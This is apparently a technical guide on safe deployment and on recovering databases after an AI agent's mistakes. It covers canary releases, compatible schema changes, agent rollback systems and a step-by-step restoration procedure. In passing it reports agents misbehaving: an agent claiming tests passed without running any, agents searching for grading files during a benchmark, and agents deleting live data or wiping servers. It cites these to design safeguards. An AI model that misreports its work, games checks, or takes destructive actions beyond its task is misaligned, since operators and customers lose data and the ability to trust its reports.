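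A system that checks many measurements will raise false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one gives a false alarm in 64% of healthy releases. Kayenta therefore combines the results into a score, and the operator decides what score is high enough. If nine of ten measurements pass, the score is 90. The one that fails could be failed payments, so the operator can mark that measurement as critical, and the canary then fails whenever that measurement does, whatever the score.

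### Faults that a canary misses

The bicycle shop gets 30 orders an hour, so a 5% canary would handle three orders every two hours. If a fault makes 1.9% of orders fail, the canary has about an even chance of running for a whole day without a failed order. It would still catch a release that breaks every order, usually within about an hour. For subtler faults, the shop would do better to place scripted test orders before the release and watch closely after it.

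A busy service has the same problem with rare operations. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a refund, and the new version breaks all refunds. In ten minutes, the 5% canary of the larger service handles about six refunds. Their failure adds 0.01 percentage points to the canary's overall error rate, which nobody would notice. To detect the fault, the operator has to measure refunds separately and wait longer for enough of them to arrive.

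Some faults take time to appear. If a new version uses an extra gigabyte of memory every hour and each server has six to spare, the servers run normally for about six hours. A release with three ten-minute tests is complete after half an hour, and most of the servers fail at around the same time several hours later. Rolling back still works, but the canary hasn't limited the damage.

A canary can also corrupt data without causing any errors. If the new version stores prices in the wrong currency, every request still succeeds at the usual speed, so error rates and latency look normal. A test of the average order value might catch the mistake.

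Limiting a canary release to 5% of traffic doesn't limit how much data it can delete. If an agent adds a cleanup job that is meant to delete abandoned shopping carts but deletes every cart, a single canary server running that job can empty the table.

### Blue-green deployment and feature flags

In a blue-green deployment, the operator runs two complete sets of servers. The blue set serves customers while the operator installs and tests the new version on the green set. Once the tests pass, the operator switches all traffic to green, and switches it back to blue if something goes wrong.

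Switching back to blue is fast, but every customer is exposed to the fault until that happens. At 2,000 requests a second, the fault the agent introduced causes 6,840 failed requests in three minutes, 20 times as many as with the 5% canary. The two sets also usually share one database, so switching back doesn't undo anything green has written.

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. The developer releases the new code with the flag off, then turns it on for staff, then for 1% of customers, and so on. If the feature fails, somebody can turn the flag off within seconds, without a new release. But an agent with access to the flags can turn a feature on for everybody at once, so changes to flags also need to happen in stages.

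### Changes that skip the stages

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure explains why operators release in stages, but it doesn't show how many of them a canary release would have caught. Large operators seem to publish little about how often their canaries catch or miss a fault. Their published accounts of two serious outages in 2025 describe changes that reached everyone at once.

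On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services failed around the world. In its incident report, Google traced the outage to new code in the system that checks incoming requests against customers' quotas. Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that release because only a certain kind of policy could trigger it. When somebody added such a policy with some fields blank, Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and the checking system crashed everywhere. The new code had no feature flag, and Google wrote that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging.

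Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of its web traffic. Its engineers were releasing a security fix in stages when an internal testing tool interfered with the release. They turned the tool off through a configuration system that applies changes to the whole network within seconds, and this triggered an old bug.

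In both cases, the company released its code gradually but had a separate, faster path for configuration. An agent that calls a cloud provider's interface directly also takes a path without stages. If it changes a firewall rule, a database setting or a DNS record, the change usually applies to all traffic. Even when it changes the program itself, it may avoid the canary:

```bash
kubectl set image deployment/shop web=shop:2.4
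# An ordinary Kubernetes Deployment replaces the servers a few at a time.
# It checks that each new one starts, but not its error rate.
```

The operator can close this gap by letting the agent propose changes only in the code repository and having the release system apply them in stages. This doesn't help with actions that can't be divided into stages, such as the call that deleted PocketOS's volume.

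Many data changes can be split into batches, though. If an agent has to correct addresses for 2 million customers, a script can change 1,000 rows at a time, check them, and continue only if the check passes. A mistake that the check catches then affects only 1,000 customers, and a copy of those rows saved beforehand is enough to repair it.

### What the old code finds when it returns

Rolling back a release restores the previous version of the program, but the database keeps any changes the new version made. This can cause three kinds of problems.

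The structure of the tables may have changed. Suppose an agent renames the *address* column in the retailer's customers table to *delivery_address* and releases matching code to a 5% canary. The rename applies to the whole database at once, so queries for *address* fail on the old servers, which still handle 95% of the traffic. Because the canary works, a release system that only compares the two versions would rate the new one much better and promote it.

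The new version may also have written rows that the old one can't read, such as orders with a new status, "partly shipped". The retailer's database handles 20 writes a second. If the canary makes 5% of them, it writes 600 rows in ten minutes, and any that use the new status may cause errors after the rollback.

Finally, the new version may have deleted data. Many migration tools let developers write a "down" script that reverses a change to the tables. If the change dropped a column, the script can add the column back but not its values, which have to come from a backup or a point-in-time recovery.

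### Changing a schema in compatible stages

A canary release runs two versions of a program against one database. Every change to the schema (the structure of the tables) therefore has to work with both. Developers achieve this by adding the new structure first, moving the data and the code over gradually, and removing the old structure last. For the retailer's renamed column, this takes six stages:

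| Stage | Change | How to return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty *delivery_address* column | Drop the new column, which no code uses yet |
| 2 | Release code that writes to both columns and reads *address* | Release the original code |
| 3 | Copy the existing addresses into the new column | No action needed, because no code reads the new column |
| 4 | Release code that writes to both columns and reads *delivery_address* | Release the code from stage 2 |
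| 5 | Release code that uses only *delivery_address* | Release the code from stage 4 |
| 6 | Drop the *address* column | Restore the column from a backup |

The copying in stage 3 should run in batches and skip rows that already have a new value:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET delivery_address = address
WHERE delivery_address IS NULL
  AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000;
```

The retailer can go back one version at any stage before the last. Going back further is riskier. Once the code from stage 5 is running, new addresses go only into *delivery_address*, so the code from stage 2 would send parcels to old addresses.

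The retailer should wait several weeks before dropping the column, because that is the only step that destroys data. An agent told to "rename this column" may well write a single RENAME command, which is correct SQL and works on an idle test database. An automated check can block any migration that renames or drops a column until a person confirms that no running code uses that column.

### A Git patch without its database

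Coding agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated machine with its own files, programs and databases. Git alone can't fully restore a sandbox to an earlier point, because it records changes to source files but not to everything else on the machine.

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a repair task in which part of the progress was stored in an SQLite database outside the Git repository. They saved the sandbox partway through and gave a new Claude Haiku 4.5 agent one of three starting points. Each attempt had a budget of 200,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes.

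| Starting point | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| The original state of the task | 0 of 5 |
| The original state plus the saved Git patch | 0 of 5 |
| A full snapshot of the machine | 4 of 5 |

The patch restored the code but not the database that the final check required. In the one failed attempt with a snapshot, the database was there, but the agent read the instructions for a remaining migration and declared the task finished without running it.

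The test was small, its task was designed to depend on the database, and it used snapshots from Daytona, where Graviet works. It measured whether an agent could continue earlier progress, not whether it could undo damage. The result is still relevant to rollback, because reverting an agent's commit in Git also leaves the agent's database changes in place.

Full snapshots were not better in general. In the main comparison, on five other tasks, 17 of 25 fresh attempts succeeded, while attempts that branched from snapshots succeeded six times. Graviet and Shah found that a snapshot preserves the previous agent's mistakes along with its progress, and that a new agent has to use much of its budget working out what the previous one was doing.

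*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's own context together with the files. The agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and return to it with a summary of what went wrong. In the paper's comparison of four strategies, this had the highest success rate with both models used. But it restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it would miss a database stored elsewhere on the machine, and it can't undo calls to outside services.

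Rolling back also doesn't help if the agent then makes the same choice again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### STRATUS: undoing a repair that makes things worse

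An operations agent that tries to fix an outage can easily make it worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the logic of a canary release to the agent's commands. It measures the service's health before and after a change, and reverts the change if health has declined.

STRATUS consists of four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The system measures the severity of a failure as a weighted sum:

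severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy servers

If the whole service is down, severity counts as infinite. Before each repair, STRATUS records the current state. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try something else.

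Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with examples like these:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a server | 12, 18, 9 | STRATUS keeps the change |
| Upgrade the program in steps | 15, 22, 11 | STRATUS keeps the change |
| Install a faulty program image | 15, 24, 30 | STRATUS undoes the change and severity returns to 15 |

They use this rule to guarantee that severity never exceeds its initial level once a repair has ended. Customers may still experience the 24 and the 30 during the repair.

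The guarantee assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. This is often realistic on Kubernetes, because operators describe the state they want and Kubernetes makes the changes needed to reach it. STRATUS can therefore save the old description and apply it again. It rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It allows only one agent at a time to make changes, but it cannot handle changes that somebody else makes in the meantime.

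Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures. On AIOpsLab it fixed 9 of 13, compared with 6 for the best alternative, and on ITBench 9 of 18. They also switched off parts of the system to see what mattered on AIOpsLab:

| Version of STRATUS | Failures fixed |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 |
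| Several attempts, undoing each failed one | 9 of 13 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed repair. This is the best evidence here that undo helps an agent finish its work, although the test had only 13 problems and GPT-4o is now an old model. The ITBench result is weaker. Restarting programs one by one solved eight of those problems, because the simulated faults, unlike a wrong setting or a broken disk, disappeared after a restart. STRATUS was also slower, taking about 13 and a half minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the best alternative.

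The severity formula can miss the loss of data. Suppose the bicycle shop's database server has a full disk, which sets off three alerts. An agent deletes an old backup to free space. The alerts stop, severity falls, and STRATUS keeps the change. STRATUS's list of destructive commands should prevent the deletion, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not catch every such command. Operators of similar systems should add measurements of the data itself, such as the number of orders and the age of the newest backup.

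*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, lists this kind of rollback among the practices for reliable agent applications and notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Transactions for agents' tasks

Databases have long offered a way to try a change before making it permanent. A transaction groups several commands so that either all of them take effect or none do. On PostgreSQL, an agent or a script can use one to check how much a command would delete:

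```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test';
-- PostgreSQL reports: DELETE 48210
-- Far more than the 12 expected test orders
ROLLBACK;
```

After the rollback, every order is still there. The check has to happen before COMMIT and should be quick, because the open transaction can block other changes to the same rows. PostgreSQL can also roll back a DROP TABLE this way, but MySQL commits it immediately.

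An agent's task usually extends beyond one database. To handle an order, the bicycle shop's agent might reserve a wheel, charge the customer $60, book a courier and send an email. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating such a task as a single transaction that commits only if the result meets the required conditions. Otherwise the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them.

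*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) takes the compensation approach. It is based on the saga, a 1987 database technique that pairs each step with an action to offset it. If a step fails, the system runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps in reverse order. If the courier booking failed, the shop's agent would refund the $60 and then release the wheel. SagaLLM also records how the steps depend on each other, so that it can cancel only the affected ones. It stores details such as booking numbers outside the model's memory, because the model may no longer have them when it needs to cancel.

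Chang and Geng's experiments concern planning, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a delayed flight, so they don't show how well compensation works on live services. Kang and colleagues included a simplified version of SagaLLM's method in their customer service tests, where it raised the average task reward in 7 of 18 combinations of model and business. As with POLAR, a higher reward doesn't show that the agents did less damage.

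### Holding back what cannot be undone

Compensation comes too late for the shop's email, which may already have told the customer that her wheel is on its way. Atomix delays such actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide the effects of an agent's calls into three main classes:

- The system carries out reversible effects, such as a refundable booking, immediately and compensates for them if the task fails.
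- It holds back changes that it can easily delay, such as writing a local file, and applies them at the end.
- It holds irreversible effects, such as an email, and tells the agent that they are in a queue. They go out only if the task succeeds.

Before finishing a task, Atomix also checks that no earlier task can still change the same data. If another agent has cancelled the order in the meantime, the first agent's work is out of date, so Atomix aborts it and doesn't send the email.

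The researchers ran a task that should have ended without an email, 100 times for each of five kinds of failure, and counted the emails that went out anyway:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

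Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods that also delay the email matched Atomix's zero, so the benefit comes from the delay rather than anything unique to Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the tools.

Mohammadi and colleagues also made calls fail at random in a simulated online shop. With a 30% failure rate per call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and returning to a checkpoint completed 16, so Atomix had no real advantage over it on this test. Most other methods completed at most two. They chose the 30% rate to stress the methods, and real services fail far less often.

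Repeating a step is dangerous when nobody knows whether it worked. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of recovery tests for agents, gives the example of a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost. The agent sees only a timeout, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice. Payment services prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request. Ordinary programs resend the same request with the same key, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request anew. If the new wording produces a different key, the service treats it as a second payment. The program around the agent should therefore create the key from something stable, such as the order number.

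### Checking the whole task before it commits

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds back outside effects, but it examines the task as a whole before releasing them. The agent works on a shadow copy of its files, while messages and other outgoing calls wait in an outbox. The system records which results each step used. At the end, it checks the combined effect against the operator's rules, then either applies everything or discards it.

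Cordon catches mistakes that look harmless when each call is checked separately. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to work. Cordon detected that the command would delete more files than its rules allowed, and discarded the deletions before they reached the real folder. An unprotected agent caused the unwanted effect in all 45 risky tasks tested. Versions of existing safeguards prevented it in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Cordon's developers designed these tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for, so the perfect score doesn't indicate how well it would do elsewhere.

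Cordon can roll back only the local changes it controls. Once it has released a message or a call to another service, it can record what happened and support compensating actions, but it cannot undo the message or call. Atomix has a similar limit when a task includes several irreversible steps, because the first may succeed and the next fail.

Both systems also depend on every call passing through them. If the bicycle shop's agent deletes the orders over its own database connection, Atomix has no record of the deletion and cannot roll it back.

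## Restoring after an agent's mistake, step by step

Where no system rolls back an agent's change automatically, people have to repair the data themselves, usually in a hurry. This order is the safest:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.
2. Suspend purge jobs and backup expiry.
3. Copy the logs and the damaged data.
4. Establish when the damage began and what it covers.
5. Choose between undeleting, selective repair and full restoration.
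6. Restore a copy beside the live system.
7. Compare the copy with the live data.
8. Merge the two.
9. Reconcile payments and messages.
10. Reopen.

The first three steps take minutes and keep the problem from getting worse. A team that starts with step 6 may choose a backup from the wrong moment or overwrite orders customers have placed since the mistake.

### Stopping the agent

Closing the agent's window may not stop a command that it has already sent to the database. On PostgreSQL, an administrator can block new logins for the agent's account and end its open connections:

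```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_agent NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'shop_agent';
```

Ending a connection also cancels any transaction the agent hasn't committed, so a mass DELETE that is still running does no damage. If the agent has been using the website's account, blocking that account takes the website down too, but the administrator should block it anyway if the agent may still be running.

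The administrator also has to revoke the agent's cloud logins, tokens and keys. If the agent used a key to assume a role on AWS, the temporary login it obtained keeps working after somebody deletes the key, so the administrator has to revoke the role's open sessions as well. If nobody knows which credential the agent used, revoking every credential on the list the team made beforehand is safer, though this may interrupt deployments.

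Stopping an agent halfway can leave a task half done. *UndoBench* finds that repeating a call is safe if nothing has changed on the outside system yet. Once a change is under way, somebody has to sort out the intermediate state before the team runs the task again.

### Keeping the backups and the evidence

Next, the administrator pauses everything that deletes old data on a schedule, such as lifecycle rules, the nightly job that purges soft-deleted rows, and any script that keeps only the newest backups. New backups can continue as long as they don't replace old ones.

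She then copies the agent's session transcript, the database's log and the cloud account's activity log to a place the agent can't reach. If the agent ran in a temporary sandbox, the transcript may disappear when the sandbox closes. She also takes a snapshot of the damaged database, because it holds everything customers have written since the mistake.

These copies should be made before any diagnosis. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on infrastructure repairs, including recovering a SQLite database from its write-ahead log. Opening the database can make SQLite merge the log into it and discard the pages needed for the repair. Of the 18 combinations of model and coding tool, 13 destroyed evidence through this kind of diagnosis in at least one attempt. A person in a hurry could easily do the same.

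### Establishing what the agent did

The agent's closing summary is the quickest account of what happened, but it is unreliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run any. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but its log contains no push command. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success was the most common kind of unfaithful claim, accounting for 235 claims (69.3%).

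Neither result shows how often an ordinary report is wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned behaviour found, but that is also a share of known problems. The figures are still a good reason to use the logs.

For control-plane calls, the provider's activity log gives the time, the identity and the resource. On AWS, this command lists recent calls by one identity in the current region:

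```bash
aws cloudtrail lookup-events \
    --lookup-attributes AttributeKey=Username,AttributeValue=shop-agent \
    --start-time 2026-11-10T13:00:00Z
```

The administrator should repeat the search for every role the agent could assume. She should also read the whole session, because the deletion somebody noticed may not be the only one.

SQL commands don't appear in this log. PostgreSQL can record every command that changes data if the owner sets *log_statement* to *mod*, but the setting is off by default, and turning it on doesn't recover earlier commands. The session transcript may help because, unlike the summary, it contains the commands themselves and the database's replies, such as the number of rows a DELETE removed.

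That number may not include every deleted row. If the order lines table has a foreign key to the orders table with cascading deletes, PostgreSQL also deletes the lines belonging to those orders but counts only the orders.

### Undeleting, repairing or restoring

| Method | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Undelete | The agent removed a whole volume, file or table, and its retention window is still open | It may conflict with a replacement that somebody has created |
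| Selective repair | The agent changed known rows or files, and people have kept using the system | Damage that nobody has identified stays in place |
| Full restoration | The damage is everywhere, or nobody can tell how far it extends | The team loses everything written since, unless it merges that work back |

Undeleting is usually best where possible, because it needs no older copy. Which of the other two methods to use depends mainly on how sure the team is about the extent of the damage.

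*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,130 pairwise comparisons of written recovery plans, in which raters tended to favour fast, tightly targeted plans over thorough ones. This is weak evidence that narrow repairs work better, because the raters didn't see the plans' results, and raters who compared the same plans agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The stronger reason for a narrow repair is that it leaves other people's later work alone.

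### How restoring the old state destroys later work

If the bicycle shop replaces its database with an old copy, it loses the orders placed since that copy was made. The order counter also goes back to its old value, so the next customers get order numbers that earlier customers already have in their confirmation emails.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after another person had edited the same file. They used four versions of the file for each situation:

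| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In another paragraph | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person, 4 of 4 |

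Restoring the whole file therefore erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it, and the file now. The same method works for rows in a database. Suppose the shop's agent has set some wrong prices, and staff have changed others since:

| Product | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | What to do |
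|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | $20 | $2 | $2 | Restore $20 |
| Helmet | $50 | $50 | $55 | Keep $55 |
| Pump | $30 | $3 | $28 | Ask the person who changed it |

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, and somebody else added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's work erased that row in both trials. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

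These cases were small and artificial. The second person always finished before the restoration began, and the recovery code was part of the test setup. The cases show how the loss happens but not how often in practice.

### Restoring beside the live system and comparing

Even for a full restoration, the team should restore to a second server and leave the live one alone until they have compared the two. A full copy of a PostgreSQL server includes its user accounts, so the login that the administrator has just blocked may work again on the copy. She should block it there too before she connects the copy to the network. The copy also must not be able to send email or charge cards.

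The team should compare the copy with the live database to find which rows exist only in the copy, which exist only in the live database, and which exist in both but differ. It should also compare the copy with a source outside the database, such as the payment service's list of charges. Otherwise it will miss orders that are in neither database.

### Merging the old data with the new

To restore deleted rows, the administrator loads the old table into a separate schema, here called *restored*, and inserts what is missing:

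```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER USER;
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT * FROM restored.orders
ON CONFLICT (id) DO NOTHING;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE TRIGGER USER;
COMMIT;
```

The *ON CONFLICT* line keeps the live version of any order that is in both tables. The two lines about triggers matter if the shop has set the database to act on each new order, such as by queuing a confirmation email. Without them, the repair could send that email to every past customer.

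Overwritten values need a different command. At the larger retailer, where an agent gave every customer the address 12 Mill Road, this repair restores an old address only if the row still holds the agent's value:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers AS live
SET address = old.address
FROM restored.customers AS old
WHERE live.id = old.id
  AND live.address = '12 Mill Road'  -- still the agent's value
  AND live.id <> 8812;               -- the one correct change
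-- Check the number of rows, then COMMIT or ROLLBACK
```

If a customer has already corrected the wrong address, the command skips her row. Waghmare and Sufi tested a conditional repair of this kind in SQLite. It restored the old value when the row had not been edited since the mistake, even if a different row had. When the row itself had changed, the command matched no rows and left the later value in place. Both trials gave the same results.

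The condition can't identify a customer who really has moved to 12 Mill Road since the mistake. A column that records when each row last changed would identify such customers. The repair also can't correct copies of the wrong address outside the table, such as parcel labels the warehouse has already printed.

### Reconciling payments and messages

After the merge, the database may still disagree with what has happened outside it. The team should look for at least three kinds of mismatch:

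- The payment service has a charge for which there is no order. The customer probably paid after the last backup, so staff need to rebuild the order or refund the money.
- A restored order has an old status. If the warehouse packed it after the backup, the database will list it as unpacked, and the warehouse may send it twice. The courier's list of parcels shows which orders have gone out.
- The agent, or the damaged data, caused messages to go out. Customers may need a correction.

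Jobs that send reminders or collect payments should stay off until staff have corrected the statuses. An agent resumed from a checkpoint may also repeat outside actions such as payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such repeats in all 10 runs that were restored and in none of the 10 that were not.

### Reopening

Before customers return, the team should place a test order and restart the website to check that the repair lasts. The team should also make a new backup, particularly if it has moved to a new server, which won't have any backups yet. It may also need to turn deletion protection, alarms and network rules back on.

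It is better to leave purge jobs and backup expiry off for a few weeks, in case somebody finds damage that the comparison missed, and to set a calendar reminder to turn them back on. The agent should get its access back only after the team has closed the route it used to cause the damage.

### Whether an agent should carry out the recovery

An agent could do much of this work faster than a person. It can write a merge query in seconds, read thousands of log lines, and keep track of details that a tired administrator might miss. Li and colleagues argue that relying on human operators for this kind of repair is neither scalable nor practical as agents become more autonomous. They also showed that choosing among an agent's plans according to human preferences led to recoveries that human raters judged to be better, but they assumed that something else had already detected the harm.

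InfraBench offers some support for this view. Gao and colleagues gave agents full administrator rights and 12 tasks, such as removing a crashed server from a database cluster or repairing degraded storage. Each of the 18 combinations had three attempts per task, typically limited to 30 minutes. The best one, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly, while the weakest completed 12. The agents didn't see the checks that the researchers ran afterwards:

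| What the check tested | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The system works again | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| The agent has removed leftovers and closed the incident | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

The agents were therefore good at getting a service running but much less reliable about the rest of the job. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. One task was based on a real incident at a university computing centre, and agents removed the marker for the open incident in only 1 of 54 attempts. Leaving the marker in place is a minor omission, but an agent that forgets to turn backup expiry back on, or to restart an alarm, leaves a problem that nobody notices.

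Some agents did further damage. A few deleted live data from a database replica or wiped a server to force it to rejoin its cluster. In the university task, some fixed the original fault but made another server unreachable. The scores for recovering the SQLite database are less reliable than the others because several agents looked for the grading files during that task.

Gao and colleagues' agents were given a description of the fault to repair, but an agent that has just made a mistake may have to notice it first. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this harder case by placing 12 models at 129 points immediately after an agent's error in simulated customer service, personal apps and similar settings. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error and finish the task without damaging anything else. In customer service, it also had to tell the user about the error.

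The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with a written repair plan. Some errors couldn't be fixed at all. Where a fix was known to exist, the best result with a plan was 54%. Most models did almost no better when told that there was an error, or even where it was. Across all models, a plan raised the share of errors corrected from about 2% to 11%, which is a good reason to write the procedure down before an incident.

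Completing the task was poor evidence that an agent had fixed the original error. In the simulated personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. In customer service runs without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error 74% of the time, but no other model did so more than 6% of the time. In another setting, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with a plan later undid the correction.

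Each model had only one run per case and condition, and ten of the 12 were open-weight models, most of them weaker than the agents that companies use for operations. Stronger models would probably do better. But Wang and colleagues describe agents failing to act on evidence of errors, a weakness that speed and knowledge don't fix. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, the record already contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agents responded to signs of trouble, but no response fully removed the faulty state. However, the runs mostly involved answering questions and programming rather than repairing live systems.

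The other danger is that the agent makes false statements about recovery. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, and if it had been in charge of the recovery, it might not have attempted one. Vanlightly argues for keeping recovery outside the agent because of such mistaken beliefs.

A reasonable compromise is to have a new agent, one that hasn't seen the first agent's conversation, prepare the work. With read-only access to the logs and the restored copy, it can list the differences and draft the SQL. A person then checks the row counts and runs the commands on the live database. This keeps most of the speed of using an agent, and a mistake in the draft does no harm unless the person misses it.

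### A timed example for the shop

Suppose the bicycle shop now starts a backup every 50 minutes, as its one-hour RPO requires, with separate credentials. On Tuesday at 14:00, the agent deletes all 61,220 orders. The times below are assumptions, and the shop should replace them with its own measurements:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:50 | A customer writes that her order has vanished |
| 14:55 | The developer stops the agent, ends its connections and revokes its credentials |
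| 15:00 | She closes the shop, which has taken 30 orders since the mistake |
| 15:05 | She has paused backup expiry and starts copying the logs and the damaged database |
| 15:15 | The transcript and the database log put the DELETE at 14:00, so she chooses the 13:20 backup |
| 15:50 | The copy is ready on a second server |
| 16:20 | The comparison finds 61,200 orders only in the copy and 30 only in the live database |
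| 16:40 | The merge is complete, with 61,230 orders in the live table |
| 17:20 | Two employees have matched the payments and rebuilt 8 missing orders |
| 17:30 | After a test order and a new backup, the shop reopens |

The shop has newer backups from 14:10 and 15:00, but both are copies of the damaged table. A script that always restored the latest backup would have brought back at most 30 orders.

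Twenty orders placed between 13:20 and 14:00 are in neither database. They are numbers 61,201 to 61,220, since the copy ends at order 61,200 and the live table starts at 61,221. The payment service has records of the charges. At ten minutes per order, the two employees need another hour after the shop reopens to rebuild the remaining 12. If one order in ten can't be rebuilt, the shop permanently loses two of the 20.

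The recovery is complete three and a half hours after the mistake, within the four-hour RTO. At the shop's earlier estimate of $7 per lost order, the 20 missing orders cost about $140. Being closed for two and a half hours costs $750 in lost profit, at $300 an hour.

The shop could reduce that second cost by reopening at 15:15, once the developer knows that the agent damaged nothing else, and closing again at 16:20 for the merge. This would work because the merge keeps new orders. The shop would gain 65 minutes of trading and save about $325. The warehouse would still have to wait for the old orders before packing them.

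## How often recovery is tested, and how to test it

The bicycle shop met its four-hour objective in the timed example, but every duration there was an assumption. In a restore test, the team restores a real backup, checks that the result is complete and usable, and measures how long the work actually takes.

### What a successful backup job leaves open

A backup job that reports success has written a file somewhere, or at least ended without an error. Each further check rules out some problems and leaves others:

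| What the team has checked | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The backup job reported success | The file is empty or comes from the wrong database |
| A recent file of the expected size exists | It is damaged, or nobody has the key to decrypt it |
| The restoration finished without errors | Rows are missing or contain wrong values |
| The data passed its checks | The website can't connect to it, or the product photos are gone |
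| The website works with the restored data | The restoration took too long, or the copy was too old |

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had not got past the first row of the table when it lost its main database on 31 January 2017. According to its postmortem, an engineer was repairing replication between two database servers and emptied the data directory on the wrong one. He stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

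GitLab then looked for its regular database dumps and found an empty storage bucket. The backup script used an old version of *pg_dump*, which stops with an error when the database runs a newer version. The script sent error emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. GitLab had also left disk snapshots off for its database servers because it thought the other backups were enough.

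GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for a test on staging. It lost everything users had entered in the database after the snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because staging had slow disks. A single attempt to restore a dump would have revealed that there were none, but nobody had tested the backups because, according to the postmortem, nobody was responsible for doing so.

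### How often organizations test

The most useful official figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, which surveys federal bodies every year. In 2025, 180 of them, or 94%, responded. In ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 67% of respondents reached the second of three maturity levels for regular backups. The figure was 59% a year earlier and 70% the year before that.

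ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* lists eight backup requirements for this level. They include two that an operator with an AI agent needs: testing restoration to a common point in time during disaster recovery exercises, and preventing privileged accounts other than those of backup administrators from changing or deleting backups.

The 67% is only a rough guide to testing, because the bodies assessed themselves and could count other controls that give equivalent protection. A body that missed the level may also test its restorations every month but fail a different requirement. The fall after 2023 doesn't show that practice got worse, because ASD changed the requirements that November. The series may end soon. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports that the agency is replacing the framework, and in October 2026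 ASD announced the ASD Essentials, which build on it.

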